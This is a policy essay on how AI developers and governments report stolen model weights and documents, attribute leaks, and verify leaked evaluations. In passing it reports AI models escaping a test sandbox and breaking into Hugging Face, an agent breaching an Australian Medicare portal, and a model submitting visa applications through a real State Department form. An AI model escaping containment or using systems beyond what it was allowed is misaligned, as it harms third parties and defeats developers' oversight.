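California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts exfiltration of model weights as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer's weights are stolen and nobody is hurt, it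 need not report the theft under the law. The definition does not mention stolen documents.

The definition also covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. In either case, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used leaked weights to build another NotPetya, which did far more than $1 billion of damage but injured nobody, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because the criminals were overseeing the model.

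An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of California's AI law. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety filters off when the models escaped the test network and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. California officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. By the officials' standard, the theft of some staff messages would not have to be reported either.

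SB 53 uses a wider definition for whistleblower protection than for incident reporting. The whistleblower definition covers a theft of weights that causes loss of property, including intangible property. An employee whose job is to guard against such thefts may therefore qualify for protection even though the employer has no duty to report one. The protection applies only if the employee reasonably believes that there is a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the law.

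New York's RAISE Act copies California's main definition but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect at about the same time.

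The European Union has the clearest rule on stolen weights. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths, injuries, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and serious damage to property. Developers who signed the accompanying code of practice also promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

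Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's duty to report AI incidents extends. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's guidance covers cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. OpenAI did report the break-in, and the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. A company that files an early, incomplete report may therefore get into more trouble than one that decides it has nothing to report.

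No US federal law clearly requires AI developers to report the theft of model weights or internal documents. In October 2026, Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department form during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had recently set up, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It called this "not optional" but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The demand probably covers stolen weights, but it may not cover stolen messages in which two managers argue about a model.

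| Rule | Theft of weights | Theft of documents | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if someone dies or is injured | Not covered | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if someone dies or is injured | Not covered | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
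| EU AI Act and code of practice | Covered for companies that signed the code | Probably not covered | Five days under the code | AI Office |
| White House statement | Probably covered | Unclear | "Immediately" | Super Intelligence Force |

Existing laws written for other purposes cover some document thefts. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, which could include staff messages with names in them. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anthropic filed for a share offering in October 2026, so this rule may soon apply to it. Neither requirement depends on whether the stolen files contain unpublished safety evaluations.

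Governments could require AI developers to report the theft of weights, unpublished evaluations of dangerous abilities and security details, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A duty to report every stolen document would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. Reports should be confidential and due within 72 hours, to give investigators a chance to find the thief before publication.

Incident reports would also be worth stealing. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. It would also help a leaker, and an agency that collected these reports from every developer would give thieves one place to find them all. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services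 to restrict access to reports about models used inside companies, but no rule can guarantee that a state agency's computers are safer than a developer's.

Fear of punishment also discourages reporting. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbour" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. In November 2026 the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The evidence is thin because Emergent is a software company and its news page relied on an unnamed official. Even if the account is right, such limits would not stop private lawsuits.

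### Plans, drills and a 24-hour rule

A report is useful only if the people who receive it know what to do. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. The same mistake would do serious harm if a developer's stolen weights were on the internet.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends measures including a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, a government response unit, formal plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. One of its three scenarios is the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor.

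During a hack-and-leak operation, a government hotline would save the hours a company might otherwise spend looking for the right official. A response unit could pass warnings to hospitals, banks and software maintainers who have no contact at the developer. Officials could agree in advance on a trigger for responding, such as the publication of weights for a model above a certain level of hacking ability, so that they wouldn't have to argue about whether the event was serious enough to act on. Drills would expose gaps, such as a plan that relies on an official who has left.

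Government response plans would need a separate section on what to do when stolen material is published. After a secret theft, officials may want to say nothing while they watch the thief, but that reason for silence disappears once anyone can download the weights. A drill should also include a leak of documents without weights, in which officials must decide whether to comment on an embarrassing memo. The Aspen Institute's 2020 exercise shows the danger of rehearsing with only one possible culprit.

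Wasil and colleagues also suggested placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. An inspector who had read an evaluation before the theft could later say whether a leaked copy was genuine. This might be the proposal's biggest benefit in a document leak, though the paper does not make that argument.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has proposed a more precise reporting rule, set out in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours.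 The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

The rule works well for stolen weights. If the developer's safety case relied on filters to keep the model from helping novices make a pathogen, the theft would weaken that case at once, because the thief could run the model without them. The developer would have to report the theft without waiting for an injury. For stolen documents, the rule would cover dangerous material, such as a guide to getting past a safeguard, but not material that is only embarrassing, such as insults about a competitor.

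The scheme covers only publicly deployed systems, although thieves may most want a model that nobody outside the company has used. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal models too. A case would also be valuable to a thief, because it would list in one document every claim the developer relied on and the evidence for each. No agency can contain files shared by torrent, so the 24 hours would mostly allow time to warn people.

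Neither proposal is law, and nobody has tried either in a real leak.

### Naming a foreign source

Publicly attributing a hack-and-leak operation takes two decisions. Investigators first judge who was responsible, using evidence such as reused servers, payments, malicious code and secret intelligence. They usually express their confidence in words. British analysts, for example, use "almost certain" to mean a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the government used that phrase about the trade papers leaked in 2019. Ministers or senior officials then decide whether to publish the judgement. Publishing it may reveal how investigators reached it, provoke the accused country or look partisan.

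Governments can take longer to decide whether to accuse a state publicly than to identify it as the culprit. In 2016, American officials waited until October to accuse Russia, partly because they feared seeming to help Clinton.

| Operation | First public release or sign | Official attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| Democratic emails on WikiLeaks | 22 July 2016 | 7 October 2016 | 77 days |
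| Macron campaign files | 5 May 2017 | 2020 by the US, 2025 by France | 3 and 8 years |
| British trade papers | 21 October 2019 | July 2020 | 9 months |
| Threatening emails to American voters | 20 October 2020 | 21 October 2020 | 1 day |
| Faked video of ballots in Pennsylvania | 24 October 2024 | 25 October 2024 | 1 day |

The two fast attributions involved fakes. In 2020 Iranian operators sent Democratic voters threats that seemed to come from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, and in 2024 Russian operators made a video that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump. Officials could expose both without confirming anything embarrassing. Leaks of genuine files are harder to attribute publicly, because naming the thief tends to confirm that the files are real. If a foreign state leaked an AI developer's memo, most people would probably make up their minds about it before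 any government named the source.

Officials can sometimes warn people before a release. If investigators know which group took which files, they can tell the developer to find its originals and alert anyone the files might endanger. Editors would then know to question anonymous sources more closely. A vague warning is worse than none because people may assume it refers to the next true story, as the reaction to the Hunter Biden laptop showed. If a warning proves wrong, officials need to correct it as publicly as they gave it.

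The United States has cut much of the staff who did this work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, put employees who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign propaganda. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the warnings about the 2024 election.

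Officials argued that such offices had strayed into policing what Americans said, and the laptop affair gave that argument some force. The cuts removed people who compared evidence across agencies and knew whom to warn. The FBI and the Justice Department still trace hackers, as their 2026 action against Handala shows, but it is unknown whether the remaining staff could repeat the one-day attributions of 2020 and 2024.

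Companies have taken over some of the public reporting on foreign influence operations. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, who once directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, calls for AI companies to publish regular reports on foreign operations that misuse their products. When OpenAI found the Russian operation behind a fake Israeli think tank, it shared information with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Company reporting works less well when the AI company is itself the victim. If OpenAI announced that a damaging leak about itself came from Russia, readers would have good reason to want independent confirmation.

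### Seizures, indictments and sanctions

The action against Handala is the best recent test of disruption. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites with a court's permission, after investigators linked them through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common method. Two belonged to Handala and two to the persona that had leaked the Albanian files in 2022. The government also advertised a reward of up to $10 million for information about state-directed attacks on critical American infrastructure.

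After the seizure of Handala's websites, FBI director Kash Patel said, "We took down four of their operation's pillars and we're not done." About a week later, Handala published his old emails on another website. The timing suggests retaliation, but nobody has publicly established when the hackers got into his account. If they had the emails before the seizure, it could not have prevented the theft, and a replacement website was cheap.

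The seizure was still worthwhile, in ways a government would miss if it judged only by whether the group published again. One site had posted threats and the personal details of about 190 people connected with the Israeli military or government. After the seizure, old links no longer led to those details. Reporters also knew from the announcement who was behind Handala before the Patel emails appeared, so they did not have to treat the group as mysterious activists.

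Indictments work best against people who travel or live where police will arrest them, such as the private investigators in the Exxon case. They have not brought to court the GRU officers charged over the 2016 hacks. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged three Iranians over the theft of files from Trump's campaign, one day after Ken Klippenstein published the Vance dossier. The following year the hackers, using the name "Robert", were still threatening to release more.

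Even without an arrest, an indictment can put evidence on the record that a government would otherwise keep secret, as the 2018 charges did.

Sanctions freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. They have little effect on an intelligence officer with no American bank account, but more on a company with foreign customers. The US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group in January 2025, and the FBI was still describing the activities of hackers linked to it in October 2026, though some of that activity may have come before the sanctions.

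The most useful sanctions for stolen weights might target companies that knowingly host them or sell access to them. These sanctions would not affect people who have their own copies. But running a large model takes many chips, so fear of losing American suppliers could discourage the commercial hosts who would otherwise make the model easy to use. This is conjecture, since nobody has tried it.

### Why people may doubt the government's word

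A government that comments on a leak from an AI developer is rarely neutral, because it may be the developer's customer and regulator and may also want it to beat foreign rivals. In early 2026, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing certain military uses while signing a deal with OpenAI.

The two weeks of export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show why outsiders might doubt a government's judgment on whether a leaked document is real. Suppose a front persona had released an Anthropic memo in the first week, describing a much worse flaw than the one that prompted the controls. If officials had confirmed the memo, they would have strengthened the case for their own controls. If the memo had appeared in July and officials had called it a forgery, they would have been defending their decision to relax the controls. They might have told the truth both times, but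 outsiders would have had no way to know.

The government's organisation makes this worse. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so the official who would help to name a foreign thief also oversees the victim. The task force chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to lead the design of the process for reporting incidents, though his department had fallen out with Anthropic months earlier. Developers may hesitate to give him candid reports, and critics may suspect that he will use them selectively.

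Foreign governments have interests too. The EU's AI Office would have less reason than the US government to protect an American company, but it regulates these companies and is investigating OpenAI. A British statement might persuade some people who distrust the US government, but the two countries share much of their intelligence, so they may be relying on the same evidence.

A government should publish as much of its evidence about who broke in as it safely can, because nobody else has that evidence. Officials can reduce the problem by saying less about whether a leaked evaluation gives a fair picture of a model, which they have no special ability to judge unless their own experts tested the model. They should keep the two subjects in separate statements, because a memo can be accurate even if Russia or China stole it.

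### Who else could vouch for a leaked document

Outside auditors may soon be best placed to help. In early December 2026, the White House task force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Three bills in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with the power to block dangerous models.

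An auditor who had read a draft before it leaked could quickly confirm that it was authentic, but the contract would have to allow this because auditors normally must keep their clients' information confidential. The contract could let the auditor state publicly whether a published document matched the one on file and whether later tests had changed the result, even if the company objected. Auditors paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient, so the contract should also prevent the company from dismissing them over such a statement.

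Independent researchers are a second choice for exposing forgeries. Citizen Lab, a university group, had no stake in David Satter's project, but it needed his cooperation to expose the forgery. It would also need an AI developer's cooperation. Evaluators such as METR understand the tests of AI models better, but they depend on developers for access to the models. A joint statement from a security laboratory and an evaluator would be more convincing than a statement from either alone, especially if the evaluator had criticised the developer before.

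A government could require developers to deposit cryptographic hashes of their safety evaluations with a body it does not control. If an evaluation leaked, people could check the leaked copy against the hash instead of relying on officials' word. The government would not have to collect the evaluations themselves, so it would not create a new archive for hackers to steal.
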